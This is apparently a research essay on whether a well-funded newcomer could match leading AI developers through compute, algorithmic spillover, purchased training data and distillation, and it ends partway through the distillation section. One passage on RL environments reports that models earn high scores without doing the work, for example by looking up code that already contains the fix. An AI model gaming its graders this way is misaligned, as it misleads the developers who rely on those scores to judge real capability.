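Gundlach and colleagues started from a 2024 estimate by Ho and co-authors that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, Gundlach's team took a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and undid individual improvements. They then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss (average prediction error). Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than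 a factor of ten. The gains also overlapped. When the team included the switch to the Transformer itself, multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured total was 7.9-fold.

Next they trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The trend implies a factor of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017, when developers began to switch. At 2023 levels, about 10^22 FLOP, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency.

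The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divided compute between model size and training data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues had advised using most of any extra compute for a larger model. A 2022 paper showed that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, a rule now known as Chinchilla scaling. At 2023 compute levels, this correction increased efficiency by a factor of 3.7. The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be as low as 20-fold.

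Davidson gives an example, again with invented numbers. Suppose mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. This saves 9% of the compute in the smaller run and 75% in the larger one. If the gain grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, that factor is about 1.3. A developer with 10^25 FLOP then has ten times the compute of one using the same method with 10^24 FLOP, but about 13 times the effective compute.

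This helps an outsider rich enough to train at the leaders' scale, because it gets the full benefit of every method it knows. Discovering such methods is harder, because small experiments can hide their value. In a test at 10^20 FLOP, mixture of experts would look like a 10% improvement, which a researcher might dismiss as noise. Some methods that help large models may even make small ones worse. An outsider that saved on experiments to pay for one enormous final run would probably miss such methods.

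The exact figures are uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a trend from tiny models across several powers of ten. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes an earlier version of their paper, in which the Transformer's advantage at 2017 levels was 91-fold instead of 77-fold. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, and better data or many small improvements could explain the gap.

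They also left out many recent methods. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply in an online debate about the research, lists more than half a dozen published by the makers of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. These include finer-grained mixtures of experts, a compressed form of the memory that attention uses, and a new optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters). Some of these may be scale-dependent too, so the study is better evidence about progress up to 2023 than after it.

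Because efficiency gains can depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models becomes 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but it stays about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the yearly gain over them is zero. A comparison with the methods of 2012 can therefore exaggerate how much developers have learned recently.

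An outsider with year-old methods should compare them with current ones at the scale of today's training runs, as Davidson describes. Using the previous year's scale instead distorts the result only slightly over so short a period. In Davidson's example, the company's gain is about threefold at 2026 compute and 2.5-fold at 2025 compute.

### The loss records of 2026

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published records of their pretraining loss. To calculate it, a developer runs a model on text it hasn't trained on and notes the probability p that the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

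OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released the company's loss figures in November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), and acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the last of these models.

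Most of that improvement is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, analysed the record for 13 models, all of which OpenAI tested on the same sample of its own code. It fitted two straight lines and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

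A loss curve normally flattens, because some of the loss is irreducible and each further tenfold increase in effective compute removes less of the rest. A steeper fall therefore suggests that the effective compute of OpenAI's pretraining runs grew much faster in 2026 than before. But effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, so we can't tell from the loss record alone how much of the growth came from better methods and how much from larger runs.

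*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation for the sudden change. It argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research, along with computing power it hadn't been able to use, to a few models in quick succession. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described one of these models, Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

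The earlier part of the record fits this account. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If gw is right, the earlier slope was unusually low and the recent one is unusually high. The average over the whole record is a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate. There would still be an acceleration, but the stall would account for part of the sevenfold increase.

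The measurements may also be misleading. OpenAI admits its sample of test data is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the figures for this. The philosopher Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, and it would be hard to explain such a large fall in 2026 by the older tokenizer change alone.

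Anthropic's loss has fallen too, according to the curve that Kaplan published in reply. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains that each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. These curves show an outsider how fast the leaders are improving, but not which of them is ahead.

### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss measures a model before RL, so it doesn't capture what RL adds. Anthropic used older models to illustrate this problem, scoring them on its own capability index, the AECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both the AECI and Epoch AI's index.

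| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a very large model, has a much lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

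GPT-4.5 suggests how much larger a training run an outsider might need to make up for missing methods. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it trails o3 by 0.42 units. At their central slope, OpenAI would have needed about twelve times as much training compute to close the gap without o3's RL. If GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, the larger run would have cost nearly $5 billion. Gundlach and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although reasoning models also cost much more to run.

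In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much of the recent progress in open-weight reasoning models comes from outside pretraining. Among models with the same pretraining loss, ECI scores rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%). Ivanov got similar results whether the test text was code, web pages or miscellaneous data, but is unsure whether they apply to the leaders' closed models.

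The timing of the leaders' progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the best ECI score began rising nearly twice as fast. Reasoning models appeared at about that time, and developers were turning to RL. The loss of OpenAI's models barely improved for most of the next two years, so an outsider tracking only loss would have missed the change.

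RL doesn't improve everything equally. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, three of four measures show faster progress. The exception is based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. RL also uses compute, so some of the gain comes from more compute rather than better methods.

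### What old methods cost in chips

These estimates allow a rough conversion from time to compute. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows g-fold a year and an outsider's methods are m months older than the leader's. The outsider's A is then lower by a factor of g^(m/12). To reach the same E, its C must be higher by the same factor:

outsider's compute = leader's compute × g^(m/12).

| Age of the outsider's methods | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 10 |
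|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.2 times | 15 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 9 times | 36 times | 100 times |

A rate of 3 is close to the Alignment Forum estimate for pretraining alone, 6 is Ho and colleagues' central figure, and 10 is the rate in the rumours. For general capability, 6 is the most reasonable starting point, because most of the lower estimates leave out RL or cover small models and older methods, and the evidence for 10 is hearsay. The Alignment Forum post's 4.5-fold estimate does include RL, but its author was open to substantially higher figures.

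At g = 6 the cost looks manageable. A leader's run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million to $210 million. To match it, an outsider would have to spend about $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion with methods a year old, or $2.1 billion to $3.1 billion with methods 18 months old. A million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would provide 35 times the compute of the leader's run. That would make up for about two years of delay at g = 6, more than three years at g = 3, and about a year and a half at g = 10.

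So an outsider with several billion dollars could apparently train an equal model without using the leaders' recent discoveries. The leaders could respond with bigger runs, since each already has more than a million H100-equivalents. The calculation also assumes that compute and methods can replace each other at a fixed rate, and there are several reasons to doubt that.

One problem for an outsider using more compute to make up for older methods is that it needs a larger model and more data. Under Chinchilla scaling, a run with six times the compute uses about 2.4 times as many parameters and 2.4 times as many tokens. With 35 times the compute, both rise about sixfold. The outsider has to find the additional data. Its larger model also needs more computation for every token it produces. This makes RL more expensive, because the model has to generate huge numbers of attempts at tasks, and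 it raises the cost of serving customers. The outsider's older methods therefore continue to add to its costs after the final pretraining run.

Because some algorithmic gains grow with scale, an outsider that lacks them needs a larger multiple of the leader's compute as runs grow. With Davidson's invented numbers, an outsider that doesn't know about mixture of experts needs four times the leader's compute if its own run is 10^25 FLOP. If the leader then trains with ten times as much compute, the outsider needs more than five times the leader's new total to keep up. A table with one column for each g can't show this, because g depends on the size of the run.

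Progress in methods is also uneven. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain up to 2023 came from two changes, so an outsider six months behind may have missed almost nothing or the most important discovery in years. An outsider may also be three months behind in pretraining but eighteen months behind in RL, in which case no single value of m describes its position. Extra pretraining compute is then a poor substitute for the RL methods it lacks, as GPT-4.5 suggests.

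Finally, the formula compares two training runs at one moment. If the outsider fixes its methods at the start and trains for three months, then at g = 6 it needs a further factor of 1.6 in compute to match a model the leader makes with the methods available at the end. The outsider also has to pay again for every generation. If it stays a year behind in methods, it needs six times the leaders' training compute each time, and the leaders' own runs keep growing. A rich actor could afford that once or twice, which would give it time to catch up in methods but wouldn't remove the need to.

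## Whether know-how stays with the developer that found it

An outsider with older methods can keep up for a generation or two by outspending the leaders, so it has about that long to learn current methods. It doesn't have to discover them all itself, because know-how spreads between developers through papers, staff moves, rumour and reconstruction. Economists call this spillover. The outsider can put most of its money into scale if spillover takes months, but if it takes years, the outsider needs either far more chips than the leaders or a research team as good as theirs.

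### How much of the lead is secret sauce

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate private know-how from computing power. They collected data on 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025, most of them open-weight. For each model they had an estimate of training compute, from the usual formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, and a score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They then fitted the equation

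ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + δ + ν + ε.

Here y is the model's score after a correction for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute. The term δ is the same for all models from one period, so it measures progress that developers share. The term ν is the same for all models from one developer. It represents the "secret sauce", which includes private algorithms but also better data, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers. The term ε covers whatever is specific to a single model.

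The fitted β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Any other effect, of size δ, is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). Shared progress between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, was equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.5, or by about 3.5 a year.

The same conversion gives each developer's advantage over a group of small developers.

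| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically clear (5% level)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 62 times | yes |
| Microsoft | 61 times | yes |
| 01.AI | 23 times | yes |
| xAI | 13 times | no |
| OpenAI | 10 times | no |
| Anthropic | 9 times | no |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7 times | yes |
| Google | 6 times | yes |
| Meta | 5 times | no |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 times | no |

Some developers clearly have know-how that others lack, but the largest advantages are in small models. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the standard error is almost as large as the estimated advantage, so the true advantage could be zero or much more than tenfold. The estimates for xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are within a factor of about two of one another, far too close to rank the four developers.

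Models from the same developer also differ a great deal. After adjusting for date, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. Some of this gap comes from specialisation and luck, and some probably comes from new methods that a company found partway through the period. ν can't capture those methods because it stays fixed. So a company could hire a team with an excellent record and still get a poor model.

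Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Their leading example compares Llama 2 70B, Meta's model from 2023, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 from early 2025. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds, the quantity on the left of the equation. By their figures, more compute contributed 2.9, which is more than the whole gain. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two companies added 0.3, while GPT-4.5's own inefficiency subtracted 1.3.

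That result depends on an outside guess that GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 FLOP, about 5,000 times as much as Llama 2. The guess looks much too high, because Epoch AI's estimates of the chips and days OpenAI used imply about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, about a thirteenth as much. With that figure and the same β, compute contributes about 2.0 of the 2.5. Compute is still the largest factor, but much of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears.

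Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the outside guesses and reported that scale was still dominant. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute they estimated at 10^25.8 FLOP. The formula gives that number only if it includes all 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts that uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the true figure is about 3 × 10^24. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1, which is the same model with further training, at 4 × 10^24. After this correction, compute explains only about a quarter of the gain from Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3. The miscount may also be why DeepSeek, a company known for efficient training, comes last in the table.

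The choice of MMLU-Pro also favours scale, because the test rewards knowledge and large models remember more facts. On a test of difficult mathematics, Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was worth a factor of 11, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro, though compute was still the main driver at the frontier.

### Why Anthropic's account differs

Kaplan's claim that better methods have dominated recent growth seems to contradict all this, and it is hard to dismiss. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. GPT-4.5 took at least three times as much compute by the lower estimate and forty times by the higher one, yet those Claude models are far more capable, so something other than training compute must account for the difference.

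*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so uncounted reinforcement learning isn't the explanation. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that Kaplan wrote "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Claude Fable, could have used more. Scale could therefore still matter for the very best model, even if most of the progress since early 2025 has come from methods.

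Part of the disagreement comes from the dates and models covered. Mertens and colleagues used data that end in March 2025, and they left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for the compute those models use while answering. Kaplan, however, cites o1's lead over GPT-4o as one example of progress that pretraining loss doesn't capture. When Mertens and colleagues included the reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale.

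Another part depends on what counts as a method. Some methods save more compute in larger runs, but the equation gives each period a single efficiency factor for models of every size. A method's extra benefit at large scale can therefore end up in β, as if compute had produced it. Mertens and colleagues looked for this by letting β change over time. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the error was so large that the rise could be chance. There is another hint in the 61 larger models from major developers, whose coefficients imply that shared progress was about 50-fold, or roughly elevenfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is much closer to Kaplan's account than 7.5-fold is.

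Developers also use compute to discover new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that investment in compute contributes to algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute would also slow the improvement of methods. If they are right, a developer that leads because of its algorithms may still have needed an enormous amount of compute for the experiments that produced them. Mertens and colleagues counted only training compute, so the results of those experiments appear in their data as secret sauce or shared progress.

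Kaplan's account is the better guide to 2026 because it rests on more recent models and on compute figures that Anthropic knows exactly. It also makes spillover more important for an outsider. An outsider could manage with mediocre methods if compute explained 90% of performance, but it has to learn what the leaders know because methods explain most of it.

### How methods spread

Published papers are the simplest way for know-how to spread, and they helped create the current field. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Papers made the first two available to everyone. Smaller developers also publish. DeepSeek, for example, described its compressed attention memory and its RL algorithm, GRPO, so OpenAI or a newcomer can use them for free.

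Unpublished know-how spreads when researchers gossip or change employers. Epoch AI mentions moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but also many toward companies with more chips, especially from universities. Pay is one reason. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, while one at DeepSeek earns $100,000 to $200,000. Even after adjusting for the cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. A rich outsider can match or exceed the leaders' pay, as Meta did, so it can gain more know-how by hiring than a poor outsider can.

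Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough to help a company reproduce it. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because other runners soon ran a mile in under four minutes once one had done it. A rival's success removes the risk that an approach is a dead end, so a company can put many researchers on it at once.

OpenAI's o1 is the best example of know-how spreading among language model developers. OpenAI previewed it in September 2024 without publishing a recipe, but said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to reason at length, and that more of this training gave better results. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Other developers followed within months. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

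AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took a little longer to copy. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. That is encouraging for an outsider, since the team had a far smaller budget than DeepMind. However, AlphaFold 2 had one well-defined task and an accepted way to score the results. A general-purpose model depends on hundreds of choices about data, training and reinforcement learning tasks, and a rival can't easily see which ones mattered.

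A developer may also copy a method long before it gets the full benefit. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's scores show a similar change only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic got the same gain from reasoning RL about a year later. Others attribute the change to AI coding agents speeding up Anthropic's research. If nostalgebraist is right, even a strong laboratory with over a million H100-equivalents took about a year to get the full benefit of a method whose existence was public.

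### What stays inside

The leading developers try hard to keep their know-how from spreading. METR, an evaluation group, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of them hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

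Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but withheld the details, which suggests that Anthropic thinks its competitors don't yet have them. Anthropic has commercial reasons to be secretive and may well overrate its own secrets, but an outsider that read every paper would still miss some of the leaders' methods.

Some knowledge is hard to pass on even when nobody hides it. A team that has trained several large models knows which faults in a run will correct themselves, how to keep tens of thousands of chips busy, and which small experiments give misleading results. Much of this knowledge is spread across many people and the code they wrote together. A new employee can bring the idea behind a method, but the employer still has to build the tools and learn to use them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch AI cites, similarly argues that copying a stronger model's outputs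 doesn't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, so a follower still has to build its own tasks and training systems.

The record of rich followers suggests that private know-how matters. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, people widely believe that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size. Yet both companies could read the same papers as everyone else and afford to hire from the leaders. Mertens and colleagues found no such inefficiency at xAI, but their figures are weak evidence because they rest on few models and on guesses about compute.

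### Whether a better method can win a lasting lead

An outsider could also try to overtake the leaders by discovering something they don't know, which needn't take many chips. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimated how much compute was used to develop 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. But among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute required doubled every year. The list also leaves out RL, the leaders' secret methods and failed experiments, which take up much of a modern research budget.

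A small team can find an important method, but keeping the lead it brings is harder. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), distinguish two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford to train a model of a given capability, and the performance effect lets every developer train a better model with the compute it already has. The developer with the most compute also benefits from the performance effect, so it tends to reach new capabilities first.

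Mertens and colleagues found both effects. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, and with small developers included it fell almost 8,000-fold. (The 50-fold figure is somewhat overstated because it depends on Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by trimming a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs, and the count leaves out the larger model's training.) Developers with little compute could reach the old frontier, but the top score had meanwhile risen from 30% to 85%.

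This leads to an argument that a poorer developer can't leapfrog the leaders for long. Suppose a leader has *r* times the poorer developer's training compute and their methods are equally good. The poorer developer then finds a method that makes training *a* times as efficient. It takes the lead if *a* is greater than *r*. Once the leader copies the method, the leader is ahead by a factor of *r* again, or by more than *r* if the method works better at larger scale.

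Suppose an outsider has a third of the leader's compute and a method that gives a fourfold gain. Its effective compute is then 1.33 times the leader's, which is worth about one ECI point at Ho and colleagues' central slope. This lead lasts only until the leader has learned the method, tested it and trained a new model. The outsider is then behind by a factor of three in effective compute, or about four points. Epoch AI allows three months for the training run alone. Judging by o1 and AlphaFold 2, the whole process might take four to seven months, though a leader with a strong research team could be quicker.

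Epoch AI similarly doubts that spillover can make up for an outsider having only a tenth of the leaders' compute, because the leaders copy too. They read the academic literature, can hire the outsider's researchers, and can study its model's parameters if it publishes them.

The argument depends on the leaders copying quickly. If the outsider keeps its methods secret, its lead lasts longer, and it can use the time to find the next method. Suppose copying takes L months and the outsider improves its methods g-fold a year, while the leaders only copy. The outsider's methods then stay g^(L/12) times better than the leaders'. At g = 6, a delay of seven and a half months makes them three times better, just enough for an outsider with a third of the leaders' compute to stay level. But the leaders also invent methods, so the outsider would have to match the pace of the whole frontier by itself,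 with fewer chips for experiments, and keep nearly all of its results from leaking. Leaks would be especially hard to prevent for a newcomer that had recruited its staff from the leaders, since the same people could go back.

The argument also assumes that the outsider has less compute. A rich outsider might have more, and copying would then help it. With three times the leaders' training compute, it would stay level at g = 6 even if its methods were always seven and a half months old. It wouldn't need to invent anything or keep secrets, because leaders who copied its methods would still have fewer chips. On this arithmetic, an outsider with that much compute would pull ahead if it could copy everything as fast as DeepSeek followed o1. If it took a year, as Anthropic may have done with reasoning RL, it would need six times the leaders' compute to stay level.

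In this argument, wealth means working chips, so the outsider is poorer than the leaders until it has more chips running than they do, however much cash it holds. Turning cash into working chips takes time. The outsider could rent enough to exceed the leaders' recent training runs, but they could respond with larger ones.

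## What data money can buy

An outsider can buy nearly every kind of training data the leaders use, for far less than it would spend on chips. But the most useful kinds are the hardest to produce in large quantities, whatever the budget.

### Text from the web and from archives

A model learns language, facts and basic mathematics and code from pretraining text. Most of this text is free. The nonprofit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of web pages, so a developer pays mainly for storage, filtering and staff. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek pretrained the model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, all from ordinary web pages and e-books.

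Everyone can download the same web pages, so developers differ mainly in how well they select and clean them. Public datasets have also improved greatly, as Patel and Han's small training runs showed, and an outsider can benefit from that improvement by downloading them. The leaders' private filtering may be even better, but nobody outside those companies can measure how much better.

An outsider that makes up for old methods by using more compute could run short of training text. With 35 times the compute, it would need about six times as many tokens. Six times DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion is nearly 90 trillion, so the outsider would probably have to repeat some text or generate more.

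Publishers and forums also sell licences to their archives, which add careful writing and specialist knowledge. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay $20 million to $25 million a year for material from The New York Times. Books cost more. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, though this was compensation rather than a licence fee. Those half a million books hold perhaps 60 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used. A rich outsider could afford many such deals, but owners often sell to more than one developer, as Reddit did to Google and OpenAI, so the outsider would often be buying data its rivals already have.

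### Expert tasks and simulated workplaces

Web text contains many descriptions of work but few complete records of someone doing it. Developers therefore pay programmers, doctors, lawyers and other experts to write tasks along with good answers, and train the model to imitate those answers through supervised fine-tuning. Experts can also write tasks with a grader, such as a test program or a marking scheme, so that the model can practise by RL.

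That practice takes place in an RL environment, which consists of the actions open to the model and the simulated surroundings that respond to them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, describe copies of Airbnb's website, Excel and a Bloomberg terminal. In the Excel copy, a task might be to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. Such practice teaches a model to use software and finish long jobs.

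The prices below date from late 2025 and early 2026.

| What the developer buys | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200–2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A contract with one supplier | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

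Finding a seller is easy. SemiAnalysis counts more than 35 companies that sell environments, and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, those copies would cost only several million dollars in total. Older data suppliers such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing also sell environments, and their main attraction is how quickly they can staff a large project.

Estimates of total spending vary widely. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by a venture capital firm, put Anthropic's spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars a year and expected it to grow three- to fivefold into 2026, which in most cases would still leave it well short of a billion. The lower figure may be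 nearer to what Anthropic actually paid, since the larger one comes from budget talks rather than signed contracts. Even $1 billion is modest beside the $19 billion that OpenAI was projected, in one estimate, to spend on R&D computing in 2026.

A billion dollars buys 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. Training on them costs at least as much again, if Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* is right. Mechanize starts from the price of xAI's Grok 4, $15 per million output tokens, so one attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50. Making 64 attempts at a task in each of five rounds costs $480. Mechanize expected attempts to become five times as long within a year, which would raise the cost to $2,400 per task. The true computing cost is probably lower, because xAI's list price includes its profit margin and Mechanize, which sells tasks, wants developers to pay more for them. Even so, a developer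 that saves $1,000 on a bad task can waste more than that in chip time.

Bad tasks are common. Models find ways to earn a high score without doing the work, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix, and closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking. Tasks also need to be the right difficulty. RL algorithms like DeepSeek's GRPO train a model by comparing its attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Buyers want the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, and may drop a task once it succeeds about 70% of the time.

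Barber and Denain's interviewees named quality control as the main bottleneck. Experts are fairly easy to find, but somebody has to manage them, check their work and make sure a language model didn't write it. One founder said quality control was all that kept the company from earning more. An outsider with ten times the usual budget therefore won't get ten times as many good tasks next quarter. It could pay for exclusive use or hire away a supplier's best managers, but both take time to show results.

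A follower's weaker model can still learn from tasks that have become too easy for the leaders' models, and non-exclusive tasks are cheap. This advantage fades as the follower nears the frontier and needs tasks hard enough for the best models. The leaders increasingly build those tasks themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret.

### Whether usage data is out of reach

When people use a model for real work, the developer learns what they ask for, where the model fails and which results they keep. Cursor builds training tasks from records of this use. These records are valuable because a company that writes tasks from scratch has to guess what users want.

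Usage data has no list price. An outsider can attract its own users with a cheap product, partner with a software company, or buy a company that already has users, as SpaceX did with Cursor. Partnerships require the other company's consent. Benchling, which makes software for biologists, works with Anthropic, and Shopify and Stripe work with OpenAI. Amazon, however, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

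Resellers also offer records of AI conversations on a grey market. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from resellers, often without the users' knowledge. A lawful outsider couldn't rely on this source, but the trade suggests that developers without enough users of their own think the records are worth buying.

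If the leaders' usage data were decisive, money would not be enough to catch them. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from early that year, ranks Anthropic last of five developers for data but first for model quality, and takes this as fairly strong evidence that data matters less than people think. Meta ranks second for data and last for quality. Across the five, the rank correlation between data and model quality is −0.3, which does not support the view that the developer with the most data will have the best models. The forecast does, however, call Google's data advantage "structural and likely permanent", because Google has Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs.

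One forecaster's ranking of five companies can't prove much, and it measures the wrong thing, because a billion people's emails and videos teach a model little about how to repair a large program. Anthropic was buying data that do teach this, and Wing thought it was the largest single customer for coding and computer-use environments. Anthropic's rise shows that a developer can lead without a search engine or a social network, but not that it can lead with poor training tasks.

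Anthropic is also no longer short of usage data. Businesses now pay it tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it for the kind of work developers most want to train on. An outsider would start without this data, and its weaker model would attract fewer difficult jobs, which would probably slow it down. But Anthropic overtook companies with far more users, so it must be possible to overcome this disadvantage.

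### How distillation works

The cheapest way to get expert answers is to have a model write them. Developers generate large amounts of training text with their own models, and an outsider without a good model can use somebody else's. Training on the outputs of a stronger model is distillation. The stronger model is the teacher and the new one the student, and the process goes as follows:

1. The developer assembles prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as programming problems or jobs that need several tools.
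2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if that is visible.
3. It discards bad answers, for example code that fails its tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the stored text token by token, as in pretraining.

In the original technical form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training reduces

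−Σ p(v) ln q(v),

summed over all tokens. A customer who pays for access to a model usually sees only its text. The student's loss is then just −ln q(v*), where v* is the token that the teacher wrote. Each token carries less information this way, because the student never finds out which alternatives the teacher nearly chose.

A model can still learn a great deal from text alone. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to train several of Alibaba's much smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI puts the total at around 4 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text in DeepSeek's pretraining. At Grok 4's price, that much output would cost $60,000. The table gives the results on AIME (a mathematics competition for American school students), MATH (a set of easier competition problems) and GPQA (a graduate-level multiple-choice science exam).

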